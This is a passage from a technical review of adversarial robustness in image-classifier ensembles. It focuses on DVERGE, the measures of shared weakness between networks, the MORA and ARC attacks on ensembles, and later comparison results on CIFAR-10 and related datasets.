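Gonçalves and colleagues also switched the trained module off, so that activations passed through unchanged. The network still had 46.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.28% with the module on and 44.28% for a network trained without one. About four-fifths of the gain therefore remained in the network's weights, and training with the additional losses seems to have produced a somewhat better network. Setting the masked channels to zero gave no further protection, since accuracy was 46.55%, slightly lower than when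 they were left unchanged.

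## Measuring whether two networks share a weakness

An attacker who has only a surrogate needs a weakness that the surrogate shares with the target, so sorting the channels of one network is not enough to predict whether an attack will transfer. DVERGE is built on a measure of this overlap, which Yang and colleagues use to train ensembles whose members have different weaknesses. If the measure works, it can also predict which pairs of networks the same adversarial example will fool.

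### A truck with the features of a dog

Take two networks, A and B, a photograph of a truck (the source) and a photograph of a dog (the target). Yang and colleagues apply feature matching to the truck, using a hidden layer of A, but keep the change within the budget:

$$x'_{A,l}(x,x_s)=\underset{z}{\arg\min}\;\|A_l(z)-A_l(x)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

In this formula, x is the dog, x_s is the truck, z is the altered truck, and A_l gives the outputs of layer l before the activation function. Ten steps of PGD give an approximate solution.

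The next step is to give the altered truck to B and compute B's loss against the label "dog". If B gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The change that misled A also misleads B, so the two networks share the weakness. If B gives "dog" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and B does not see the dog that A sees. The measure repeats this with the roles swapped and averages over random pairs of photographs and random layers:

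$$d(A,B)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[L_B\big(x'_{A,l}(x,x_s),\,y\big)+L_A\big(x'_{B,l}(x,x_s),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here y is the label of the target image. A high d means the networks have different weaknesses. The altered images are ordinary inputs, so A and B can have different architectures.

The average can hide a large difference between the two directions of transfer. Suppose that A's altered images lead B to give "dog" a probability of 0.8, but B's altered images lead A to give it only 0.01. Then d is 2.4, close to the 2.3 that an even guess among ten classes would produce, although attacks transfer well from A to B. The loss also depends on confidence. If a network gives one class 99% and another 1%, doubling its logits reduces the 1% to 0.01% and raises the loss for that class from 4.6 to 9.2 without changing the network's prediction.

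A high loss also doesn't prove that B resisted the attack. If B classifies the altered truck as a ship, the loss against "dog" is high, even though an attacker who wanted any error has succeeded. A low d is therefore good evidence of a shared weakness, but a high d is weaker evidence against one.

### What the budget lets through

The matching objective contains no term for robustness. Without the limit on pixel changes, the best solution would be the photograph of the dog itself, which matches A's activations perfectly and has all of a dog's features, robust or not. The limit keeps the image close to the truck, so the procedure can copy only features that can be altered by changing each pixel value by at most ε. This is the only reason to call the copied features non-robust, so which features count as non-robust depends on ε.

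Yang and colleagues tried three budgets on two ordinarily trained ResNet-20s, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The matching error is the distance between A's activations on the altered image and on the target. The last column shows the average loss converted into a probability (a geometric mean).

| Budget | Matching error in A | Loss of B against the source label | Typical probability B gives the source class |
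|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.056 | 1.726 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.793 | 3.302 | 3.7% |
| 0.07 | 0.703 | 4.738 | 0.9% |

A larger budget gives a closer match and makes B less likely to recognise the truck. But these losses are computed against the label "truck", whereas d uses "dog", so they don't measure how often B classified the images as dogs. The third column's name in the paper, "diversity loss", is also easy to misread. The two networks are the same in every row, and a higher value means that images made on A mislead B *more*.

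Robust content may enter at a perturbation budget of 0.07, which is about 18 brightness levels and more than twice the usual limit. A pattern that a change of this size can reverse may still be robust at 0.03, the budget at which Yang and colleagues test transfer. Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest perturbation that changed shared features in an adversarially trained network averaged 0.051, so a budget of 0.07 is often enough to alter features that robust networks use.

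Features that the change shifts only slightly can matter too. DVERGE draws source and target images independently, as in the random-label set where Goh found that robust features leak. The largest possible shift in a linear feature is proportional to the budget, so it is 2.3 times as large at 0.07 as at 0.03. The altered images therefore probably contain some robust content, although an ordinary network also responds to fainter patterns that are easier to copy. Researchers could estimate how much by giving the altered images to an adversarially trained network and counting how often it also predicts the target class.

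A large perturbation may also damage the picture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that at 16/255, a common budget in transfer research, a high success rate may reflect this damage rather than a shared weakness. In their test of this on photographs from an ImageNet-style set, PGD at 16/255 caused errors in only 6.2% of cases when transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary architectures. When the perturbations came from a robust Swin-B, a type of transformer, the error rate on four ordinary networks was 78.5%.

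Wang and colleagues recommend either a budget of 4/255 or an attack that must produce a chosen wrong label. The measure d meets the second condition, since damaging an image of a truck will seldom be enough to make a network label it a dog. The losses in the table don't meet that condition, because anything that obscures the truck raises them.

### Agreement with transfer attacks

To check the measure, Yang and colleagues tracked an ensemble of three ResNet-20s during DVERGE training. On 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly, they computed d at a budget of 0.07 and measured the success rate of ordinary PGD transfer attacks at a budget of 0.03. As training went on, d rose and the success rate fell.

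The agreement between d and transfer success is partly built in, because the altered truck is itself an adversarial example with a target label. Yang and colleagues liken the relation between the two to that between a network's training loss and its training accuracy. The check still has some value, because the transfer attacks used a smaller budget and did not match hidden layers. But the networks were trained directly to resist each other's altered images, so both quantities should have improved. A harder test would measure whether d predicts transfer better than a single trial attack does, across many independently trained networks.

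An average over all ten pairs and both directions may also hide the pairs that matter most. In an ensemble of five networks trained with a matching budget of 0.07, 79% of the adversarial examples made on the second network fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made on the fourth fooled the second. Most other pairs were less vulnerable to each other than they had been with a smaller matching budget. Yang and colleagues do not explain this and give no value of d for the pair.

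### Comparing gradients

Two measures from 2019 do not require an attack at all. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compare the gradients of the networks' losses on the same image. If two gradients point the same way, a perturbation that harms one network should harm the other. They measure this with cosine similarity (CS), which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For N networks they combine all the pairs into the gradient alignment loss, or GAL:

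$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{1\le a<b\le N}\exp\big(\mathrm{CS}(\nabla_x L_a,\nabla_x L_b)\big)$$

This is a smooth substitute for the highest similarity of any pair, which is harder to minimise during training. However, the score can be only slightly worse when two networks have identical gradients. Three networks with perpendicular gradients score 1.10, while three networks score 1.24 if two have identical gradients and the third has the opposite one. This may help explain why, when Yang and colleagues trained three networks with GAL, more than 80% of adversarial examples still transferred between two of them.

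Kariyappa and Qureshi checked their results with a second measure. They looked for sets of mutually perpendicular perturbations, each of which fools the ensemble, and found them less often after training with GAL. This supports the idea that the networks shared fewer weaknesses.

The gradient at the original image is nevertheless a poor guide to the rest of the budget if it changes direction quickly. *TRS* (2021), a study of when attacks transfer, makes this precise. For attacks with a target label and an ℓ2 limit ε, it proves that the probability of transfer between networks F and G is at most

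$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. The numerator adds up the two networks' average losses on clean images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either network has on the attacker's target label. B limits the size of the gradients, β limits how fast they change as the image changes, and S̄ is the highest cosine similarity on any input. Going from identical gradients (S̄ = 1) to perpendicular ones (S̄ = 0) lowers the expression in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. Perpendicular gradients therefore tighten the bound a little, but it also takes small, slowly changing gradients to guarantee low transfer.

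*TRS* reports that a CIFAR-10 ensemble trained only to have perpendicular gradients kept 56.1% accuracy under a single-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.02. Fifty steps of PGD with half that budget reduced its accuracy to zero. These figures describe the whole ensemble, not transfer between its members, but they show that perpendicular gradients at the attack's starting point can guarantee little protection.

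### Comparing the runner-up classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, look at the networks' outputs instead. Their method, ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), removes the correct class from each network's probabilities on a clean image and scales the remaining ones to a vector of length 1. Ensemble diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span:

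$$\mathrm{ED}=\det\big(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\big)$$

The columns of M̃ are the scaled vectors. For two networks, ED equals one minus the squared cosine similarity of their vectors. Suppose networks A and B both give "dog" a probability of 0.90 on a photograph of a dog. A gives 0.08 to "cat" and 0.02 to "horse", and B does the reverse. The cosine similarity is then 0.47 and ED is 0.78. ED would still be 0.78 if both networks gave "dog" 0.999 and divided the remaining 0.001 in the same proportions, so ED can be high even when the networks' predictions differ only slightly.

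Two networks can disagree about whether a dog looks more like a cat or a horse and still both stop recognising it after the same perturbation. Pang and colleagues reason that networks with different second choices are less likely to make the same mistake under attack. Yang and colleagues counted any misclassification as a successful attack, even if the networks made different mistakes. They found that 60% to 70% of attacks transferred between networks trained with ADP, compared with 3% to 6% for three networks trained with DVERGE. The comparison favours DVERGE, which trains against something close to a transfer attack, but ADP's weak result is still a good reason not to use diversity on clean images as a measure of shared weakness.

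### Later measures

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, avoid the circularity by defining similarity in terms of transfer. They attack each of two networks with PGD at 8/255, test the resulting images on the other, and take the logarithm of the success rate averaged over both directions. They count only images that both networks classify correctly. Their measure is close to d without the hidden layers and the target label, but they present it as a measure of similarity, not as a predictor of transfer.

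They applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar clean accuracy. The basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, contributed most to the differences. The design of the first layers mattered about as much as the choice of activation function or normalisation. The result can help in choosing a surrogate among ordinary networks, but it doesn't identify the features the networks share.

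A measure that uses only clean images would be more informative if it predicted transfer, because its agreement with transfer would not be built in. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested one such measure, centered kernel alignment, on 20 convolutional networks. It compares how two networks' layers arrange the same set of images. They found no attack for which similarity correlated consistently with transfer across all the networks.

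A decision tree did better on some attacks. Given the similarity and the number of layers in each network, it predicted the transfer rate to within one percentage point in 96% of test cases for targeted attacks that do not use the network's weights. For targeted white-box attacks, it was that accurate in only 3% of cases, and its error was larger than that of always predicting the average. Similarity may have contributed little to the accurate predictions, since the number of layers almost identifies a network and the rates the tree predicted well varied little.

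The transfer rates look odd. Klause and Bunzel report 75% for PGD with a target label and 46% without one, although causing a particular error should be harder than causing just any error. The figures would make more sense as the share of images that the networks still classified correctly. This reading would reverse the direction of any correlation but not change its strength, so the largely negative result would still hold.

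Wang and colleagues also use gradients but discard their exact size. Their adversarial sensitivity map marks each pixel value as +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the gradient, or as 0 if the gradient's magnitude is below a small threshold. They measure the similarity of two networks as the average cosine similarity of their maps over 100 images. For defences without usable gradients, such as image compression, they instead record how the defence's output responds to random noise.

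The comparison covered four ordinary and four adversarially trained (robust) classifiers. Similarity was near zero between ordinary networks and between ordinary and robust ones, but consistently positive between robust networks, even those with different architectures. Attack transfer followed the same pattern. At 4/255, PGD attacks transferred between robust networks 5.8% of the time. That rate is low, but robust networks also resist white-box attacks, and transfer averaged about 18% of the white-box success rate on each target. PGD attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to other ordinary architectures only 2.8% of the time, although they succeeded 100% of the time on the ResNet-50 itself.

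Some of this agreement is also built in, because PGD moves each pixel value according to the sign of the gradient, and the map records that same sign. The result still matters for diagnosis, because adversarial training can evidently leave different networks with similar remaining weaknesses. Networks with the same architecture, meanwhile, can share few weaknesses if only one of them is robust. At 4/255, 0.4% of attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a robust one, and 5.6% transferred the other way. None of the 69 networks that Hwang and colleagues compared was adversarially trained, so their ranking of architectural components may not hold for robust networks.

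## Ensembles trained to have different weaknesses

Independently trained networks tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples, so averaging their predictions adds little protection. Transfer attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.02 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ensemble of eight ResNet-20s to zero. Yang and colleagues designed DVERGE to give the sub-models different weaknesses. A perturbation made on a surrogate model should then mislead only a few of them, and their averaged probability should still be highest for the correct class. Each sub-model keeps useful but non-robust features, so the ensemble should lose little accuracy on clean inputs.

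### Training on one another's altered images

DVERGE makes its training images by the same feature matching as the diversity measure d, for example by giving a photograph of a truck the features that sub-model A finds in a dog. One could then train another sub-model, B, to maximise its loss on the label "dog". But that loss has no upper limit, and maximising it could make the training diverge. Yang and colleagues instead train B to classify the altered image as a truck. The final objective for sub-model i is

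$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),(x_s,y_s),l}\;\sum_{j\neq i} L_i\big(x'_{j,l}(x,x_s),\,y_s\big)$$

Here x is the dog, x_s is the truck and y_s is the truck's label. The altered truck x′ matches the dog in layer l of sub-model j, and L_i is the loss of sub-model i. This version also fixes a flaw in d, which rewards B even for classifying the altered truck as a ship. The objective leaves out unaltered photographs because the altered ones stay close to them.

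The training works as follows:

1. Train all the sub-models in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, pick one of the 20 layers at random.
3. For each batch of target images, draw a second batch of source images at random. Run ten steps of PGD on each sub-model to produce its own altered versions of the source images.
4. Update each sub-model once, using the altered images from all the others and the labels of the source images.
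5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 200 passes.

With three ResNet-20s this took 10.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

Adversarial training uses attacks on the network itself, which push it to stop using its non-robust features. A DVERGE sub-model learns only from attacks on the other sub-models, so it can keep a non-robust feature that they don't use. An earlier method also trained a network on adversarial examples from other networks, but those networks stayed fixed, whereas DVERGE trains all its sub-models together.

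Sub-models can also satisfy the objective by learning robust features. A robust feature of the truck survives any perturbation within the budget, no matter which sub-model the attack targets, so a sub-model that learns robust features will also classify the others' altered images correctly. To the extent that this happens, DVERGE reduces the sub-models' weaknesses instead of making them different.

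### Results on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20s on 1,000 test images. For the transfer attacks they made 30 adversarial versions of each image on three surrogate ensembles, and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. In one test the surrogates were ordinary ensembles. In a harder one, the attacker knew the defence and trained the surrogates with it. The white-box attack was PGD with 50 steps and five random starts. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.03:

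| Training and number of sub-models | Clean | Transfer from ordinary surrogates | Transfer from surrogates with the same defence | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| ADP, 8 | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL, 3 | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| GAL, 8 | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
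| Adversarial training, 3 | 77.2% | 73.2% | not reported | 48.2% |
| Adversarial training, 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | not reported | 48.9% |

DVERGE withstands transfer attacks better than the two earlier ensemble methods, and adding sub-models makes it more robust, while it makes GAL less robust. But an attacker who trains their own ensemble with the same defence roughly halves DVERGE's accuracy, using only the training data and a published method. An attacker with DVERGE's weights reduces its accuracy to very little.

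Adversarial training is more robust than DVERGE to larger perturbations, even in the transfer attacks that DVERGE was designed to stop. With eight sub-models, DVERGE has 85.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01, compared with 78.2% for adversarial training. The two are about level at 0.02, and at 0.07 DVERGE has 11.2% accuracy and adversarial training has 63.9%.

DVERGE's advantage is its clean accuracy of about 91%, but the comparison exaggerates it because ResNet-20 is a small network and adversarial training needs a large one to work well. The most robust model in Bunzel's collection has higher clean accuracy than DVERGE.

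### Separate weaknesses or fewer weaknesses

Yang and colleagues attribute the robustness of DVERGE to low transfer within the ensemble, which was only 3% to 6% with three sub-models. Some of their other experiments suggest that low transfer only partly explains the robustness. The table shows their results for different feature-matching budgets during training.

| Sub-models | Matching budget in training | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack at 0.03 | White-box attack at 0.01 |
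|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 92.9% | 4.2% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 92.7% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 91.4% | 53.2% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 92.3% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 91.5% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 90.2% | 66.5% | 42.3% |

With three sub-models and a matching budget of 0.03, transfer between sub-models was already down to 8–10%, but attacks from outside surrogates still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 4.2%. Raising the budget to 0.07 lowered internal transfer by about five percentage points and raised accuracy under outside attack by 49 points. The small drop in transfer can hardly explain the whole gain. One likely reason is that an attack on a single sub-model mainly exploits its weaknesses, while a perturbation made on an ensemble of ordinary networks can change many non-robust features at once.

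Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles with feature matching in one fixed layer. Matching in deep layers gave the lowest transfer between sub-models but weaker ensembles. Accuracy under outside transfer attacks at 0.03 was 32.8% with matching at the end of the last block and 37.3% at the output layer, compared with 50.7% and 50.2% at the ends of the first two blocks. Matching in those shallow layers allowed more transfer but made each sub-model harder to attack directly. Yang and colleagues found this surprising and left it for further study. Choosing a random layer for each pass gave 51.0%, because it combined some of both effects.

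DVERGE therefore seems to work partly by making each sub-model more robust. This would also explain why the large matching budget helps, because a sub-model that has to recognise trucks after changes of 0.07 per pixel value needs features that are fairly robust at 0.03.

The ensemble of five with a matching budget of 0.07 contained the pair with 79% transfer. It resisted outside transfer attacks better than the other ensembles of five, but its white-box accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with a matching budget of 0.05. Some pairs in the ensembles of eight also remained highly vulnerable to each other, and those ensembles lost 5.5 points. Yang and colleagues suspect that such pairs are connected to the lower white-box accuracy. That would make sense, because a white-box attacker can look for the sub-models that are easiest to fool together, whereas an outside attacker does not know which ones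 they are.

### Adding adversarial training

To improve white-box robustness, Yang and colleagues added an adversarial training term to the objective:

$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\sum_{j\neq i} L_i\big(x'_{j,l}(x,x_s),y_s\big)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_i(x_s+\delta,y_s)\Big]$$

The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. With λ = 1 the results were:

| Training and number of sub-models | Clean | Transfer at 0.03 | White-box at 0.01 | White-box at 0.03 |
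|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 3 | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| Both, 3 | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |
| Adversarial training, 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| Both, 8 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

The combination has higher clean accuracy and does slightly better against transfer attacks and weak white-box attacks, but it does worse against white-box attacks at the usual budget. Yang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the networks' limited capacity, which leaves less room for robust features if the networks also learn diverse non-robust ones.

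The number of sub-models matters because the first term sums over all the other sub-models. In an ensemble of eight, each sub-model has seven DVERGE losses and only one adversarial loss, so a larger ensemble moves the balance towards clean accuracy. Halving λ moved it back. The combination also differs from plain adversarial training in more than the objective, because its attack during training targeted each sub-model separately rather than the whole ensemble.

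### Why averaged gradients misled the attackers

Yang and colleagues checked their white-box results by increasing PGD from 50 to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, so they concluded that the attack had converged. But more steps do not help if the attack follows a poor direction. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) identified two reasons why this happens with ensembles.

The first problem is that the ensemble averages probabilities. If a sub-model gives "truck" a probability of 0.9999, small changes to its logits barely change that probability. The gradient through this sub-model is therefore close to zero, and PGD gets almost no information about how to fool it.

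The other problem is that diverse sub-models have gradients that point in different directions, so the gradients partly cancel when PGD adds them up. PGD also uses part of the perturbation to fool sub-models that the attacker doesn't need to fool. Suppose the image shows a truck, and two sub-models give "truck" 0.50 and "dog" 0.40, while a third gives "truck" 0.02 and "dog" 0.97. The averages are 0.34 for "truck" and 0.59 for "dog", so the ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, fooling three out of eight sub-models was often enough to fool the ensemble.

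Their attack, MORA (model-reweighing attack), therefore gives each sub-model its own weight and works with logits. It raises the loss

$$L\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_m w_m z^{[m]}\Big)+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{norm}\big(z^{[E]}\big),\;y\Big)$$

where z^[m] contains the logits of sub-model m and z^[E] is the output of the ensemble. The function norm rescales each set of scores by the lead of the correct class, and β, between 0 and 1, mixes the two parts. The weight w_m measures how much the ensemble's lead for the correct class would change if the lead in sub-model m changed. It is zero for a sub-model that already makes a mistake. For averaged probabilities, the weight is proportional to

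$$s_{\hat y}\,(1+s_y-s_{\hat y})$$

where s_y and s_ŷ are the sub-model's probabilities, softened by a temperature, for the correct class and for its strongest competitor. A sub-model with 0.55 and 0.45 gets a weight of 0.495, and one with 0.90 and 0.10 gets 0.18. MORA thus concentrates on sub-models that are close to a mistake.

Yu and colleagues attacked the networks that Yang and colleagues released. The next table shows DVERGE's accuracy with averaged probabilities, which Yang and colleagues used. The last column shows its accuracy with averaged logits.

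| Sub-models | Budget | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA | MORA, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 44.49% | 30.58% | 25.26% | 36.84% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 10.16% | 6.33% | 0.78% | 3.17% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.43% | 1.59% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 20.33% | 10.12% | 4.73% | 10.80% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% | 60.49% |
| 8 | 0.02 | 26.66% | 22.98% | 16.94% | 23.31% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 8.28% | 6.84% | 2.34% | 4.42% |

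MORA was also fast. Against three sub-models at a budget of 0.01, it did more damage in seven steps than the competing gradient attacks did in 500.

Yu and colleagues tested 36 combinations of defence, ensemble size and way of combining the outputs at a budget of 0.02, and accuracy was 2% or less in 27 of them. DVERGE with eight sub-models was the clear exception. No ensemble trained with ADP, GAL or TRS had an accuracy above 3.5%. Yu and colleagues believe that DVERGE resists attacks better because its sub-models train on adversarial examples, as in adversarial training, while the other methods add a penalty for similarity. This fits the evidence that DVERGE makes the individual sub-models more robust.

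DVERGE was more robust when it averaged logits instead of probabilities, and PGD came within 1.5 points of MORA at a budget of 0.02. Most of the earlier overestimate of DVERGE's robustness therefore came from averaging probabilities, not from conflicting gradients. Averaging logits is a simple improvement, but the ensemble still fails at the usual budget.

At a perturbation budget of 0.03, DVERGE with eight sub-models has an accuracy of 65.0% against transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates, 32.0% against transfer attacks from surrogates with the same defence, 10.7% against white-box PGD and 2.3% against MORA.

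DVERGE combined with adversarial training lost much less accuracy. Under MORA at 0.03, it had 42.65% accuracy with three sub-models, 40.75% with five and 39.35% with eight, one to two points below its PGD results. Yu and colleagues were surprised that larger ensembles did worse, and they suggest that ensembles may harm robustness. A simpler explanation is that a larger ensemble gives more weight to DVERGE and less to adversarial training, which would also account for the rise in clean accuracy from 83.78% to 86.69% over the same three ensembles.

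### Choosing a sub-model at random

An ensemble can pick one of its sub-models at random for each input instead of averaging their outputs, so an attacker doesn't know which one will classify the image. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) builds such an ensemble from three released DVERGE networks, each equally likely to be chosen. The ensemble's accuracy under attack is the share of sub-models that classify an attacked image correctly, averaged over all the images.

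The usual attack on a randomised ensemble runs PGD on the average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this can fail even for linear classifiers, because the averaged gradient is that of a classifier that may not be in the ensemble. For example, suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular gradients, an image lies 0.8 from each decision boundary, and the attacker's ℓ2 budget is 1. Moving the image straight towards one boundary fools that classifier and halves the expected accuracy. The averaged gradient points halfway between the two directions, so a step of length 1 along it moves the image only 0.71 towards each boundary, less than the 0.8 needed to fool either classifier.

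Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the sub-models one at a time, estimates the nearest decision boundary of each, and adjusts the current perturbation so that it should cross that boundary. It then scales the result back to the allowed size and keeps it only if the average accuracy does not rise. After going through all the sub-models, it starts again from the new point. For linear classifiers that all classify the original image correctly, they proved that ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists within the allowed size.

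At a perturbation size of 8/255, the randomised DVERGE ensemble had 43.36% accuracy under PGD on the average loss, close to the 45.66% of a single adversarially trained ResNet-20. Under the ARC attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 14.88%.

This result is more informative about DVERGE than about randomisation. Each sub-model had about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for another one, and almost none on those made for itself. If an attacker could fool only one sub-model at a time, the ensemble would therefore keep about 58% accuracy. An accuracy of 14.88% means that, on average, only 0.45 of the three sub-models were right. For more than three-quarters of the images, at least two sub-models were therefore wrong about the same altered image. Low transfer between two networks means that an attack on one seldom fools the other by accident, but an attacker who targets both may still find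 one altered image that fools them.

### What DVERGE was meant to stop

In 2020, before either of these attacks, Yang and colleagues said they were trying to defend against transfer attacks, which they considered common in practice because users of a deployed model usually cannot see its weights. They left white-box defence to adversarial training and relied on ordinary computer security to keep the weights secret. They also acknowledged that an attacker can sometimes recover information about a hidden model by querying it.

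This answers most of the criticism from the white-box results, although Yang and colleagues also claim higher white-box robustness than earlier ensembles. DVERGE is more robust in that setting, but at a budget of 0.03 its accuracy is almost zero, compared with zero for the earlier ensembles. The results with surrogates that have the same defence are harder to answer, because such an attacker needs no access to the target's weights. The accuracies of 23.8% and 32.0% may even be too high, because Yang and colleagues made those perturbations with ordinary gradient attacks on ensembles, the kind of attack that MORA improves on. It is an open question whether MORA's perturbations would also transfer better, since a stronger white-box attack doesn't always produce more transferable examples.

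### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability*, propose FDT, an ensemble defence that uses adversarial examples made against a separate network instead of extracting features from its own sub-models. FDT breaks each image down into frequencies. The strong ones carry most of the visible content, and FDT treats the weak ones as non-robust. In a picture of a truck, for example, it replaces weak frequencies with those of an adversarial example that the separate network classifies as a dog, and keeps the label "truck". Training on such images should make a sub-model harder to push from "truck" to "dog". CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs of an original and a target class. In an ensemble of three, each sub-model leaves out a different 30 pairs, so two of the three train against any given attack and should resist it. The best version, FDT-hybrid,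 also replaces the weakest frequencies with noise.

They compared it with DVERGE, using three sub-models each:

| Dataset and type of sub-model | DVERGE, clean | FDT-hybrid, clean | DVERGE, AutoAttack at 0.01 | FDT-hybrid, AutoAttack at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.37% | 90.20% | 43.34% | 51.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.32% | 94.18% | 43.23% | 63.45% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 66.16% | 66.70% | 11.23% | 16.41% |
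| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 96.28% | 96.73% | 52.02% | 57.54% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 51.46% | 64.21% | 0% | 2.66% |

These robust accuracies are probably too high for both methods. Yu and colleagues measured 30.58% under AutoAttack for three DVERGE sub-models on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and 25.26% under MORA. Zhang and colleagues cite MORA but did not use it. Their accuracies for the ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at 0.01 are also higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD. They define the ensemble's output as a majority vote, which has no usable gradient, and Yu and colleagues found that standard attacks overestimate the robustness of voting ensembles. The ranking of the two methods could still be right, but we can't confidently infer it from these figures.

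The same study measured transfer between sub-models at a budget of 0.02. About 90% of adversarial examples transferred in an ordinary ensemble, 34% to 37% with FDT-hybrid, and 25% to 29% with DVERGE. DVERGE had the least transfer of the six methods compared, but its rates were much higher than the 3% to 6% that Yang and colleagues had found with a larger budget. Part of the gap may arise because Yang and colleagues left out images that any sub-model misclassified without an attack. If the ranking by robustness is right, FDT was more robust than DVERGE despite having higher transfer and not isolating the features of each sub-model.

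Zhang and colleagues also compared a larger version of FDT with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its eight WideResNets had 93.72% clean accuracy and 34.61% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three adversarial training methods had clean accuracy between 84.90% and 86.15%, and between 49.08% and 55.71% under attack. Even if one accepts the favourable figure for the ensemble, training without attacks on the sub-models themselves gave much less robustness than adversarial training.

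DVERGE has also fallen behind among ensembles that do use adversarial training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, compared several of them at a budget of 0.031:

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 36.05% | 60.01% | 15.81% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 34.70% | 57.53% | 15.96% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 39.06% | 53.98% | 18.11% |
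| DVERGE | 85.38% | 44.27% | 54.67% | 18.88% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 47.71% | 53.87% | 22.32% |
| CEAT, tuned for clean accuracy | 89.14% | 46.74% | 63.90% | 24.16% |
| CEAT, tuned for robustness | 85.74% | 51.75% | 59.90% | 27.72% |

CEAT, their own method, trains the sub-models to cooperate instead of making them differ. When training one of three sub-models, it compares the probabilities that the other two give to the correct class of an attacked image. If they disagree, the third sub-model decides the outcome, so CEAT gives the image more weight. The version tuned for robustness multiplies one of the training penalties by e⁴, or about 55, when the other two give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and by 1 when they agree. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that DVERGE addresses each sub-model's own vulnerabilities but not those of the ensemble as a whole. The lack of a MORA test matters less here,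 because Yu and colleagues had found that AutoAttack and MORA agreed to within 0.1 points on DVERGE with adversarial training.

The DVERGE loss can still be useful as a component. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds ensembles of compact networks and compares four diversity losses on CIFAR-10. The DVERGE loss scored highest on four of five accuracy measures with both a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, though usually by less than a percentage point.

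Making sub-models more robust can also make their weaknesses more similar. In its chapter on ensembles, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) lowered the networks' Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. The networks became individually more robust, but attacks transferred more easily between them, which limited the ensemble's robustness. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in adversarially trained networks. The chapter's remedy, LOTOS, makes the networks more diverse again and can be added to other ensemble methods.

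In October 2026, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still listed DVERGE among the ensemble defences, next to newer methods such as iGAT. *CEAR* (2026) also trains sub-models to reduce transfer, but it adds certification to the evaluation by calculating a perturbation size below which the ensemble's answer should not change. Certified accuracy does not depend on finding the best attack, which the early white-box tests of DVERGE failed to do.

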